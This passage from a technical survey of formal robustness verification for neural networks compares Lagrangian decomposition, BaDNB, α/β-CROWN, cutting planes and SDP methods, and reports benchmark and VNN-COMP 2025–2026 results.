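The rearrangement, called Lagrangian decomposition, sorts the constraints of the LP relaxation into groups. The first group contains the input set S and the first linear step. Each later group contains one layer of triangles and the linear step that follows it.

The weighted sums z of a hidden layer then belong to two groups, because one group computes them and the next applies the activation function to them. Each group gets its own copy, and a new constraint requires the copies to agree. If z_A is the copy in the group that computes the sums and z_B is the copy in the group that uses them, the verifier maximises

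output + Σ ρᵏ·(z_Bᵏ − z_Aᵏ)

where the multiplier ρ puts a price on disagreement. Weak duality makes the result a valid bound for every ρ. There is one multiplier for each hidden unit, compared with two in the 2018 dual.

Once the copies may differ, nothing links the groups, and each has a simple solution:

- In the first group, the verifier maximises a linear function of the inputs over S, as in the 2018 method.
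- For a unit that might switch, it maximises a linear function of z and a over a triangle. The maximum lies at a corner, so it compares the values at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).
- For a unit that never switches, it sets z to its lower or upper limit.

The 2020 paper derives similar formulas for the sigmoid.

### Why the same multipliers give a tighter bound

Let μ be the multipliers for the linear steps in the 2018 dual and λ those for the activation steps. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network, setting ρ = μ in their dual gives a bound at least as tight as the 2018 dual gives with μ and any λ, provided both duals use the same intermediate bounds.

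We can see the difference on the two-unit network by setting both linear-step multipliers to −1/2 and leaving the activation multipliers at 0:

| Contribution | 2018 dual | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Two weighted sums | 1 + 1 | – |
| Two activations | 2 + 2 | – |
| Two units, each with z and a together | – | 1 + 1 |
| Bound | 7 | 3 |

The 2018 dual maximises −z/2 and a separately, so it combines z = −2 with a = 2 for the same unit, which the triangle forbids. The decomposition maximises a − z/2 over single points of the triangle. At the triangle's corners, this value is 1 at (−2, 0), 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 2), so each unit contributes only 1.

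With activation multipliers of −1, the 2018 dual also gives 3, but the 2018 method fixes these multipliers in advance only for the last hidden layer and has to search for them in earlier layers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two duals agree whenever each λ cancels the total coefficient of its activation in the Lagrangian. The decomposition is therefore the 2018 dual with this choice built in, which leaves a smaller search space that still contains the best multipliers. Salman and colleagues had already written down this restricted dual but had not studied whether it made the search faster.

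### Two ways to search for the prices

The first solver is a subgradient method like the one from 2018, except that it adjusts ρ to reduce the disagreement z_B − z_A.

The multipliers don't settle easily under this method, because the solver returns only corners of the triangles. In the two-unit network, the best multipliers are −1/2, and with those values the inputs x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 make both entries of z_A equal to 1. But the solver sets each entry of z_B to −2 or 2, so z_A and z_B still disagree, and the next step moves ρ away from the optimum. Shrinking the steps over time limits how far ρ moves away.

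The second solver, a proximal method, adds a penalty proportional to the squared disagreement between the copies. The groups' solutions can then lie between the corners, such as at z_B = 1 with an activation of 1.5, where the copies agree. The penalty links the groups again, so no formula gives the maximum. The solver instead uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, one layer at a time. For each layer, it replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best corner with the formulas above, and moves part of the way there, using a formula for the best distance.

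In the experiments, the solver made only two such passes before each update of ρ. The final bound is still sound because the verifier computes it from ρ without the penalty.

Both solvers mostly multiply by the network's weight matrices, as forward and backward passes do, so they can use the fast GPU routines written for training, including those for convolutional layers. The software processes the bounds for a whole layer as a batch, like a batch of images. Bunel and colleagues could solve several hundred LPs at once on one GPU. The 2021 system computed up to 45,000 bounds at once when it updated the limits of hidden neurons.

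### Comparison with Gurobi and the 2018 dual

The first test used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs and a perturbation radius of 12/255. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, solved each LP exactly to give a reference value. The researchers chose the number of iterations for each of the three dual solvers so that their average times were about the same. Solving the decomposition with the subgradient method gave bounds consistently closer to the LP optimum than those from the 2018 dual, and the proximal method's bounds were closer still on average.

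Gurobi was by far the slowest, and stopping it early loosened its bounds without saving much time. The papers show times per bound for this test only in plots. De Palma and colleagues say the dual solvers need about a thousand times as much computation as CROWN, which uses a single backward pass and gives a looser bound.

As both papers describe it, the test bounds the largest lead the correct label could have, rather than the smallest, so it can be used to compare the solvers but not to certify images.

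The second test measured the effect on complete verification. Branch and bound splits a problem by fixing one ReLU as active or inactive, bounds the two cases, and repeats this until it has settled every case. Each problem involved one CIFAR-10 image and one wrong label, and had a one-hour time limit. The researchers kept an earlier branch-and-bound method, BaBSR, and changed only how it bounded each case. The table shows the average time, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

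| Network | ReLUs | Gurobi | 2018 dual | Decomposition (proximal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 427 s (6.5%) | 369 s (5.8%) |
| Wide | 6,244 | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 891 s (18.0%) |
| Deep | 6,756 | 3,007 s (54.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

Most of the improvement over Gurobi came from running a dual method on a GPU, and the 2018 dual could also run on one. Decomposition cut the running time by a further 14% to 24%. The dual methods also had a hardware advantage, since Gurobi ran on a single CPU. De Palma and colleagues later gave Gurobi six cores in a test on 100 problems per network, and the proximal method was 1.7 to 3.8 times as fast as Gurobi, down from 3.3 to 7.8 times in 2020. In that test, the proximal method took about 20% less time than the 2018 dual on the two larger networks and almost the same time on the smallest.

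Gurobi's bounds were tighter, so it needed to examine far fewer cases. On the smallest network in the later test, it averaged about 7,000 cases per problem, compared with about 166,000 for the proximal method. The proximal method was still faster overall because each of its looser bounds took so little time to compute.

However, branch and bound timed out on 53% to 84% of the problems when it used the very loose one-pass bounds from CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method. De Palma and colleagues think this is partly because a one-pass method starts afresh on each new case, while a dual solver can start from the multipliers of its parent case.

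### The 2021 branch-and-bound system

De Palma and colleagues then built a complete verifier around the proximal solver, called BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound). It made three more changes:

- **Choosing which ReLU to split.** BaBSR estimates the effect of every possible split in one backward pass. BaDNB uses a similar estimate only to pick up to two candidates per layer. It then computes quick bounds for both cases of each candidate and chooses the split whose worse case has the best bound.
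- **Computing intermediate bounds once.** BaDNB takes the better of the CROWN and Wong–Kolter limits at the start and does not update them after each split. This loosens later bounds but leaves time to examine more cases.
- **Adjusting the number of iterations.** Deep in the search, each further split improves the bound less, so BaDNB spends more iterations on each case.

The table shows the average time in seconds as the researchers added each change.

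| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 | 1,237 | 783 |
| Proximal solver instead of Gurobi | 809 | 499 | 207 |
| New splitting rule | 527 | 246 | 31 |
| Intermediate bounds computed once | 329 | 230 | 11.4 |
| Adjustable iterations (BaDNB) | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |

On the deep network, the splitting rule gave the largest relative improvement, making the verifier more than six times as fast. The paper's reported speed-up of up to 50 times also comes from this network, where ERAN, another verifier, took 546 seconds. On the base network, BaDNB was only 2.6 times as fast as ERAN and timed out slightly more often (7% compared with 5%).

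BaDNB also handled larger networks. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs, at a radius of 2/255, it took 211 seconds on average and timed out on 4.9% of problems, compared with 1,314 seconds and 25.6% for BaBSR with Gurobi. On the network with 49,411 ReLUs, at a radius of 8/255, it averaged 667 seconds and timed out on 14.3%, compared with 1,461 seconds and 35.7%. VeriNet, the next fastest verifier on both networks, averaged 846 and 1,225 seconds. The comparison is unfair to VeriNet because it had only five minutes per problem, but each timeout counted as a full hour.

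All five networks had been trained with methods meant to make them robust and, in at least three cases, easy to verify. The results do not show how BaDNB would perform on a verification-agnostic network.

### Searching over the network's values instead

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, solved the same LP relaxation without searching for multipliers. In the triangle relaxation, an activation can lie anywhere between the ReLU and the upper side of the triangle. The reformulation writes its position as a mixture of the two:

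a = (1 − θ) · ReLU(z) + θ · u(z − l)/(u − l)

where θ lies between 0 and 1. Given the inputs and every θ, a forward pass computes all the other values. The only remaining constraints are the limits on the inputs and on θ, so the verifier can use projected gradient steps, as a PGD attack does. If every θ stays at 0, the search is an ordinary attack on the real network.

On the two-unit network, the new search can escape from x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0, where a PGD attack gets stuck. If both θ start at 1/2, each activation is 0.375 and rises with z, so the search can move. It raises x₁ and both θ to 1, where the output reaches the LP maximum of 3.

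The output reached in this way can only approach the LP maximum from below, so it is not a proof. But the backward pass also computes how much the output would change with each activation, and these numbers can serve as multipliers in a weak-duality bound. In the example, they give a valid bound of 3 from the first step. The verifier can stop once the bound and the output reached are close enough.

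Because θ multiplies functions of z, the new problem is not convex, and a gradient search could in principle stop at a point that is not the global maximum. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues proved that this cannot happen except at certain degenerate points. When no step raises the output, θ is 1 for each activation whose increase would raise the output and 0 for each whose increase would lower it. Each activation then already has the value that is best given its multiplier, and no change to the inputs helps either, so the output equals the dual bound. Since the output cannot exceed the LP maximum and the dual bound cannot fall below it, both equal the LP maximum.

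The exceptions occur where the ReLU meets the upper side of the triangle. For example, if a single unit has z between −2 and 2, its output at z = −2 and θ = 0 is 0 and both gradients are zero, although the maximum output is 2. Setting θ to 1 leaves the output at 0 but makes it rise with z, so the search can continue. A modified algorithm makes such corrections throughout the network and always converges to the global maximum, though the guaranteed limit on the number of steps can be very large. The proofs assume smooth functions, which strictly excludes the ReLU, but the bounds are valid without this assumption.

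The experiments used the simple algorithm, without the corrections, on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Interval arithmetic supplied the intermediate bounds.

| ReLU network | Method | Average bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,308 hidden units | Interval arithmetic | 743 | 3 ms |
| | 2018 dual | 544 | 711 ms |
| | Nonconvex method | 435 | 177 ms |
| 46,912 hidden units | Interval arithmetic | 2.4 million | 3 ms |
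| | 2018 dual | 1.6 million | 1,100 ms |
| | Nonconvex method | 1.5 million | 175 ms |

The nonconvex method needed an average of nine iterations on the first network and five on the second, while the 2018 dual used 500 and 284. One reason is that every forward pass carries a change in the inputs through to the output. The paper gives an artificial problem with n linked variables in which standard first-order methods need at least n − 1 iterations to move the first variable, while the reformulation can solve the problem in one iteration. Two general-purpose solvers took about 13 and 170 seconds on a network with only 100 hidden units and were impractical for the larger networks.

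These bounds are far too loose to verify anything, because the relaxation itself was extremely loose with intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic. The solver contributed little to the looseness, since it always came within about 1% of the LP optimum on the largest network. The researchers did not compare their method with Lagrangian decomposition, so the tests do not show which is faster.

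## How did these ideas carry into later branch-and-bound verifiers?

While the Oxford and DeepMind researchers were building BaDNB, a group at several American universities built a similar verifier from linear bound propagation. Its program, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2021 and 2026. It uses the branch-and-bound framework and a splitting rule from the Oxford and DeepMind papers but computes its bounds differently. On seven networks that DeepMind had used to test SDP-FO, α,β-CROWN's core algorithm verified more images than SDP-FO and took less than a minute per image, compared with more than 20 hours for SDP-FO.

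### Splitting the two-unit network

The triangle relaxation bounds the two-unit network's output by 3, and the SDP relaxation lowers the bound to 2.41. Branch and bound splits ReLUs into their active and inactive cases, and reaches the true maximum of 2 with no relaxation stronger than the triangle.

| Case | Output | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 inactive | a₂ | 2 |
| Unit 1 active | x₁ + x₂ + a₂ | 3 |
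| Unit 1 active, unit 2 active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Unit 1 active, unit 2 inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The first split settles the case where unit 1 is inactive. When unit 1 is active, the triangle for unit 2 gives x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits unit 2 as well. Each of the three resulting cases has a bound of 2, so the output never exceeds 2.

On a real network, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases and removes a case when its bound proves the specification. The search ends if an attack finds a counterexample in one of the cases. A complete verifier can also stop early and serve as an incomplete one, because the largest bound among the remaining cases is valid for the whole problem.

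Some verifiers split input ranges instead of ReLUs. This works well for collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Why the search favours fast bounds

Branch and bound spends much of its time on cases it will have to split again, and computing an exact bound for these cases is mostly wasted effort. In the example, an LP solver would return a bound of 3 for the case with unit 1 active, the same as before the split.

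A dual method can stop work on a case as soon as its bound settles the case, or when the bound is improving too slowly. It can also start each new case from the multipliers of the case that was split to create it. Those multipliers give a bound at least as tight as the original case's bound, because a split only removes possibilities.

Branch and bound splits a problem into independent cases, so a GPU can bound many of them at once. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) processed up to 400 cases together, while the LP-based verifiers it was compared against split one at a time. However, De Palma and colleagues found that branch and bound timed out on most problems when it used one-pass bounds from CROWN, because those bounds were too loose. Xu and colleagues made them tight enough by optimising them.

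### Optimising the slopes

CROWN picks the slope α of each ReLU's linear lower bound by a simple rule. Xu and colleagues improved the slopes with gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN.

Because the slopes correspond to multipliers in the dual of the LP relaxation, with fixed intermediate bounds the best slopes can match the LP bound but not beat it. But the intermediate bounds also depend on slopes, and α-CROWN can tighten them at the same time.

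Suppose we add a third unit to the small network, with z₃ = 0.5 − a₁ − a₂. Since a₁ + a₂ is never below 0, z₃ is at most 0.5. But with both slopes at 1/2, the lower limit on a₁ + a₂ is −1, so the upper limit on z₃ is 1.5. The lower limit on z₃ is −2.5. An LP with these limits can only show that the third unit's output is at most 1.125. With both slopes at 0, the upper limit on z₃ falls to 0.5, and so does the bound on the unit's output, which is now exact.

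In the one example that Xu and colleagues plot, an LP rebuilt with the improved limits gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN. The advantage of α-CROWN is that it finds such limits quickly, without solving LPs.

With the same splitting rule, α-CROWN and Lagrangian decomposition took almost the same time on the hardest problems for the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks (634 and 628 seconds on average). α-CROWN was faster on the other two, taking 375 seconds to decomposition's 511 on the wide network and 82 to its 230 on the deep one.

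### A multiplier for every split

α-CROWN treats a split unit as linear but ignores the condition that defines the case. Suppose the verifier is working on the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the backward pass has reduced the output to x₁ + x₂/2. If we ignore the condition, the maximum over the box is 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. This point does not belong to the case. The true maximum is 0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

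Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, gave each split a multiplier β, which cannot be negative. In the example, the verifier maximises

x₁ + x₂/2 − β(x₁ + x₂)

The extra term is never negative when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so the result is a valid bound for this case. Over the box, the maximum is |1 − β| + |1/2 − β|:

| β | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 |

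Any β from 0.5 to 1 gives the exact answer. Larger values can make the bound worse than it would be if the split were ignored, but the bound is still valid.

Without these multipliers, bound propagation can fail even after every ReLU has been split. In the example, the function is already linear, so no further split would lower the bound of 1.5. Bound propagation can also miss contradictions between splits. Xu and colleagues therefore called an LP solver when bound propagation stopped making progress, which in their tests meant that 12,000 unsettled cases had built up. If the LP settled a case or showed it was impossible, the verifier then checked the case it had been split from, to try to discard the whole branch.

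With β-CROWN, the bound itself exposes contradictions. Suppose one split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and another requires x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0. Giving both splits the same multiplier β adds

−β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = −β

to the function being maximised. The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without an LP solver.

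Wang and colleagues proved that, if the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as an LP that includes the split conditions. β-CROWN can also optimise the intermediate bounds. Neurons in the same layer then share a set of slopes, because a separate set for every hidden neuron would require too many variables. The joint problem is not convex, but every setting of the slopes and multipliers still gives a valid bound.

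The table gives each verifier's average time on 100 problems for each of the three networks, with the share of timeouts in brackets. The time limit was one hour per problem. BaBSR and FSB (filtered smart branching) are splitting rules, and FSB was introduced with BaDNB.

| Bounding method and splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
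| α-CROWN, BaBSR | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB (decomposition, FSB) | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

On the base network, β-CROWN with FSB examined more than five times as many cases as BaDNB in well under half the time. But the table combines figures from different groups, so part of the difference may come from hardware or software. When De Palma and colleagues ran BaBSR with an LP solver on the base network, it averaged 1,352 seconds, compared with 2,368 in the table.

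### Which ideas came from Oxford and DeepMind?

Later verifiers drew most clearly on this work for their search method. Both American papers use a framework from a 2018 paper by Bunel, Kohli and others, which showed that many earlier complete verifiers were forms of branch and bound. The α,β-CROWN team still cites that paper in describing its 2026 entry in Ladner and colleagues' competition report. The American group also used splitting rules from the same line of work. On the base network, replacing BaBSR with BaDNB's rule nearly halved β-CROWN's running time.

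The two groups seem to have moved from LP solvers to GPU-based bounds independently. Xu and colleagues describe Lagrangian decomposition as concurrent work, and Wang and colleagues say the same of BaDNB.

β-CROWN's bounds build on CROWN and Wong and Kolter's backward network. The β multipliers come from applying weak duality to the split constraints during the backward pass. Wang and colleagues show that the same bound follows from Wong and Kolter's LP when the split constraints are added to it. They list DeepMind's 2018 dual among earlier bound propagation methods, but their derivation does not depend on it.

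Wang and colleagues criticise Lagrangian decomposition because it needs many iterations and its bounds are no tighter than the LP's. β-CROWN's bounds are also no tighter than the LP's when the intermediate bounds are fixed. Its main advantages are that it needs less computation to reach a good bound and can tighten the intermediate bounds as it runs.

### How β-CROWN compared with SDP-FO

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on seven adversarially trained networks from the SDP-FO paper. They also ran PRIMA, which tightens the LP relaxation with linear constraints that link several ReLUs. The table shows verified accuracy, the average time β-CROWN took per image, and the share of images still classified correctly under a PGD attack. The perturbation radius is 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

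| Network | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | β-CROWN time | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| CNN-A-Adv | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 21.1 s | 76.5% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| CNN-B-Adv | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 32.2 s | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 11.6 s | 63.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 5.8 s | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 5.6 s | 49.5% |
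| CNN-A-Mix | 39.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 49.6 s | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8% | 48.5% | 50.5% | 5.9 s | 57.5% |

SDP-FO needed more than 20 hours per image on MNIST and more than 25 on CIFAR-10, according to Wang and colleagues. They estimated that checking 200 images would take 5,400 GPU-hours, so they copied the published accuracies instead of rerunning the method.

Those accuracies come from 500 images, while β-CROWN ran on 200. Where both papers report attack results for the same network, the results differ by up to 3.5 points, so β-CROWN's lead of two or three points on the "Mix" networks could be due to sampling. The SDP-FO figure for the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv is probably the CNN-A-Mix figure copied by mistake.

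β-CROWN's leads of 27 points on the MNIST network and 14 on CNN-B-Adv are too large for sampling to explain. Wang and colleagues also compared the bounds themselves on 100 random test images for each network, and β-CROWN's bound was tighter for every image. β-CROWN took 3 minutes per bound and SDP-FO took 178, so β-CROWN was about 60 times as fast in this comparison, rather than thousands of times as the table suggests.

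The SDP relaxation is tighter than the triangle relaxation on many single problems, but β-CROWN can bound thousands of cases in the time SDP-FO needs for one. Each split also tightens the relaxation by removing a triangle. The result weakens the case for semidefinite methods on networks of this size, including networks not trained to be verifiable. However, β-CROWN left nearly a fifth of the images undecided on CNN-B-Adv, its hardest network in the table.

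### Using one settled case to settle others

Branch and bound can repeat the same reasoning across many subproblems. Cutting planes reduce this repetition. They are extra linear inequalities that remove points from the relaxation without removing any counterexample.

Suppose that we want to prove that the two-unit network's output never exceeds 2.5. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, and let the relaxation also allow values in between. Each activation then satisfies a ≤ 2s. Once the verifier has settled the case with both units active, it knows that no counterexample can have both switches at 1. It can therefore add s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 to the original problem, which gives

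a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2(s₁ + s₂) ≤ 2

This settles all the other cases at once.

GCP-CROWN (2022) extended bound propagation to general cutting planes by giving each one a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS (2024) derives cutting planes from subproblems that branch and bound has already verified. α,β-CROWN now includes both methods and Shi and colleagues' method for splitting nonlinear functions other than ReLU. For small networks, it can instead use a mixed-integer solver with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

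NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in 2026, uses a related idea from logic solvers. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records a rule that stops the search from trying that combination again.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in both years combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation on GPUs.

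The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, each with its own time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637.

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new.

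Another entry, SuperSimple, ran an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so branch and bound may not explain the whole difference in proofs between the two.

The table shows how many instances the top three tools solved on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Largest network (parameters) | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
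|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Image generator with discriminator | 68 million | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 1.7 million | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
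| Lyapunov stability | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that branch-and-bound verifiers were still limited to small models, far from the scale of ImageNet. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, an ImageNet architecture with about 150,000 input values.

However, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN left 77 instances unsolved on vision transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, although it finished tenth overall. No tool found a counterexample to any of them. On the traffic-sign networks, which use a sign function in place of the ReLU, tools found counterexamples but proved no specifications.

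A new benchmark uses networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. To select the instances, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the runs timed out overall, but 14.3% did for a widened CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. That network had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a verified accuracy of 60.3%, which would rise to 74.6% if all the undecided images were safe. The standard-width network had a verified accuracy of 66.0%, so a better verifier could change which network looks best at this radius. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of the runs timed out, so a better verifier could add little to verified accuracy.

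### What became of jax_verify

DeepMind presented jax_verify together with two new verification algorithms, according to Analytics India Magazine. The library runs on JAX, Google's software for numerical computing. A user supplies a network and bounds on its inputs, chooses a method such as interval arithmetic or CROWN, and receives bounds on the outputs.

The owner archived DeepMind's jax_verify repository on 21 October 2024, which made it read-only. Two of the 2026 competition entries, Bright and Agate, use JAX, but neither team mentions jax_verify in its description. Bright implements the optimised bounds of α-CROWN and β-CROWN. The American group's library, auto_LiRPA, is still in use as the basis of α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple.

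## How much tightness is lost as networks grow?

Verifiers usually leave more cases undecided on larger networks, but the number also depends on how the network was trained and how the specification limits the perturbation. Any relaxation that encloses each ReLU in a triangle has a limit on its tightness that more computation cannot remove. Researchers have overcome this limit by relating neurons to one another and by splitting the problem into cases.

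### The methods side by side

The table lists the largest network for which each method has produced a useful bound in experiments so far. The last column gives each method's upper bound on the two-unit network, whose true maximum is 2. In the table, n is the number of neurons.

| Method | What it ignores | Growth in memory and time | Largest network with a useful bound | Two-unit bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
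| Interval arithmetic | All links between neurons | About two passes through the network | 1.8 million hidden units, after interval training | 4 |
| Linear bound propagation | Links within a layer, and one lower side of each triangle | Time grows with the square of the number of layers | Runs on very large networks, but is often too loose alone | 3 |
| LP relaxation | Links within a layer | Solver: time about n³. Duals: memory about n, one forward and backward pass per step | 47,000 hidden units, partly trained with intervals | 3 |
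| SDP with diagonal dominance | Errors that cancel on average, and some interactions | Memory about n, a few passes per step | 47,000 hidden units, partly trained with intervals | 2.41 |
| Full SDP, interior-point solver | Errors that cancel on average | Memory n⁴, time n⁶ | About 1,000 neurons | 2.41 |
| SDP-FO | Errors that cancel on average | Memory about n for the search, n² for the final check | About 20,000 neurons | 2.41 |
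| Branch and bound | Nothing, given enough time | Number of cases can double with each split | 138 million parameters | 2 |

The cubic growth for the LP comes from *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and applies when the solver also computes every intermediate bound.

Some of these orderings have been proven for methods that use the same intermediate bounds. The LP relaxation is never looser than interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation, and its duals reach the same bound as the LP with the best multipliers. Diagonal dominance can never give a tighter bound than the full SDP, while SDP-FO reaches the full SDP's bound if its search finishes. *(DNN)^2* uses the doubly non-negative relaxation, an SDP whose bound lies between the full SDP's bound and the exact answer.

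Other orderings vary from case to case. Linear bound propagation with a badly chosen slope can be looser than interval arithmetic. Salman and colleagues point out that the LP can be tighter than the plain SDP when a layer has a single neuron. The SDP's large lead over the LP on adversarially trained networks and branch and bound's lead over SDP-FO are experimental results.

Azuma and colleagues describe a sequence of semidefinite relaxations whose bounds converge to the exact answer under mild conditions. But the number of unknowns grows rapidly with each step, so researchers look for networks on which an early relaxation in the sequence is exact.

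### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, many groups were developing faster methods to approach the LP bound. Salman and colleagues tested how much solving the LP exactly would help. For each image, they solved two LPs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest intermediate bounds the relaxation allows, then one LP for each wrong label. Their experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

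The first experiment covered nine fully connected MNIST networks in 11 combinations of network and radius. The table shows five of them. "Best LP" refers to the perfect solver. The mixed-integer solver had up to an hour per problem. All figures are shares of the test images.

| Training and radius | Wong and Kolter's one-pass bound | Best LP | Mixed-integer solver | After PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
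| Adversarial, 0.05 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 (one hidden layer) | 32.5% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 88.5% |
| Standard, 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 42.7% |

In the seven combinations with standard or adversarial training, the best LP closed 3% to 36% of the gap between the one-pass bound and the attack. Some of the remaining gap may come from images that a stronger attack would break. But the mixed-integer solver proved many more images safe than the LP did, so much of the gap comes from the relaxation.

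On the four networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, however, the best LP came within 0.3 to 2.8 points of the exact answer, which the mixed-integer solver found every time. The barrier is therefore a problem mainly for networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

The second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, and it included convolutional networks. On MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest PGD perturbation that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all the networks. Networks with random weights gave similar results.

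Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to the 2018 dual, Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN, but not to semidefinite relaxations or branch and bound.

### Relaxations tighter than the triangle

The triangle relaxation loses information because it treats each ReLU's range separately and ignores which combinations of values can occur together. In the two-unit network, z₁ and z₂ can each reach 2, but not at the same time, because |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2.

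PRIMA, the multi-neuron verifier in the β-CROWN comparison, uses this kind of information. It encloses the possible inputs to a small group of ReLUs in a joint region, then derives linear constraints on the group's outputs. In the example, the joint region is a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum of the two ReLUs is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the diamond, 2, at a corner. The verifier can then add the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which makes the LP exact. A large layer has too many possible groups for PRIMA to include them all.

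Anderson and colleagues found a way to improve the relaxation without grouping ReLUs. They relaxed each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. For the first unit, the upper side of the triangle is

a₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2

This is the average of two tighter bounds, a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Both are valid because neither input exceeds 1 or falls below −1. The second unit similarly satisfies a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding two of these bounds gives

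a₁ + a₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2

The bound is again exact, although each constraint involves only one ReLU.

The number of such constraints can double with each extra input to a unit, so a solver starts with a few and adds others when its current solution violates them. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) turned this approach into a fast propagation method that outperformed the best possible method limited to the triangle. In 2021, De Palma, Bunel and others developed a GPU-based dual solver for the same relaxation. It keeps multipliers only for a small "active set" of constraints, which it enlarges as it runs.

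Branching also gets past the barrier, because each split replaces a ReLU's triangle relaxation with a straight line. In the β-CROWN tests, branching verified more images than PRIMA's constraints on each of the seven networks.

### Why the shape of the perturbation matters

In most experiments so far, the permitted inputs form a box. Other specifications use a Euclidean ball, which limits the length of the whole perturbation. Researchers also use Euclidean balls to limit changes to an image generator's latent code. These can represent changes in meaning rather than in individual pixels.

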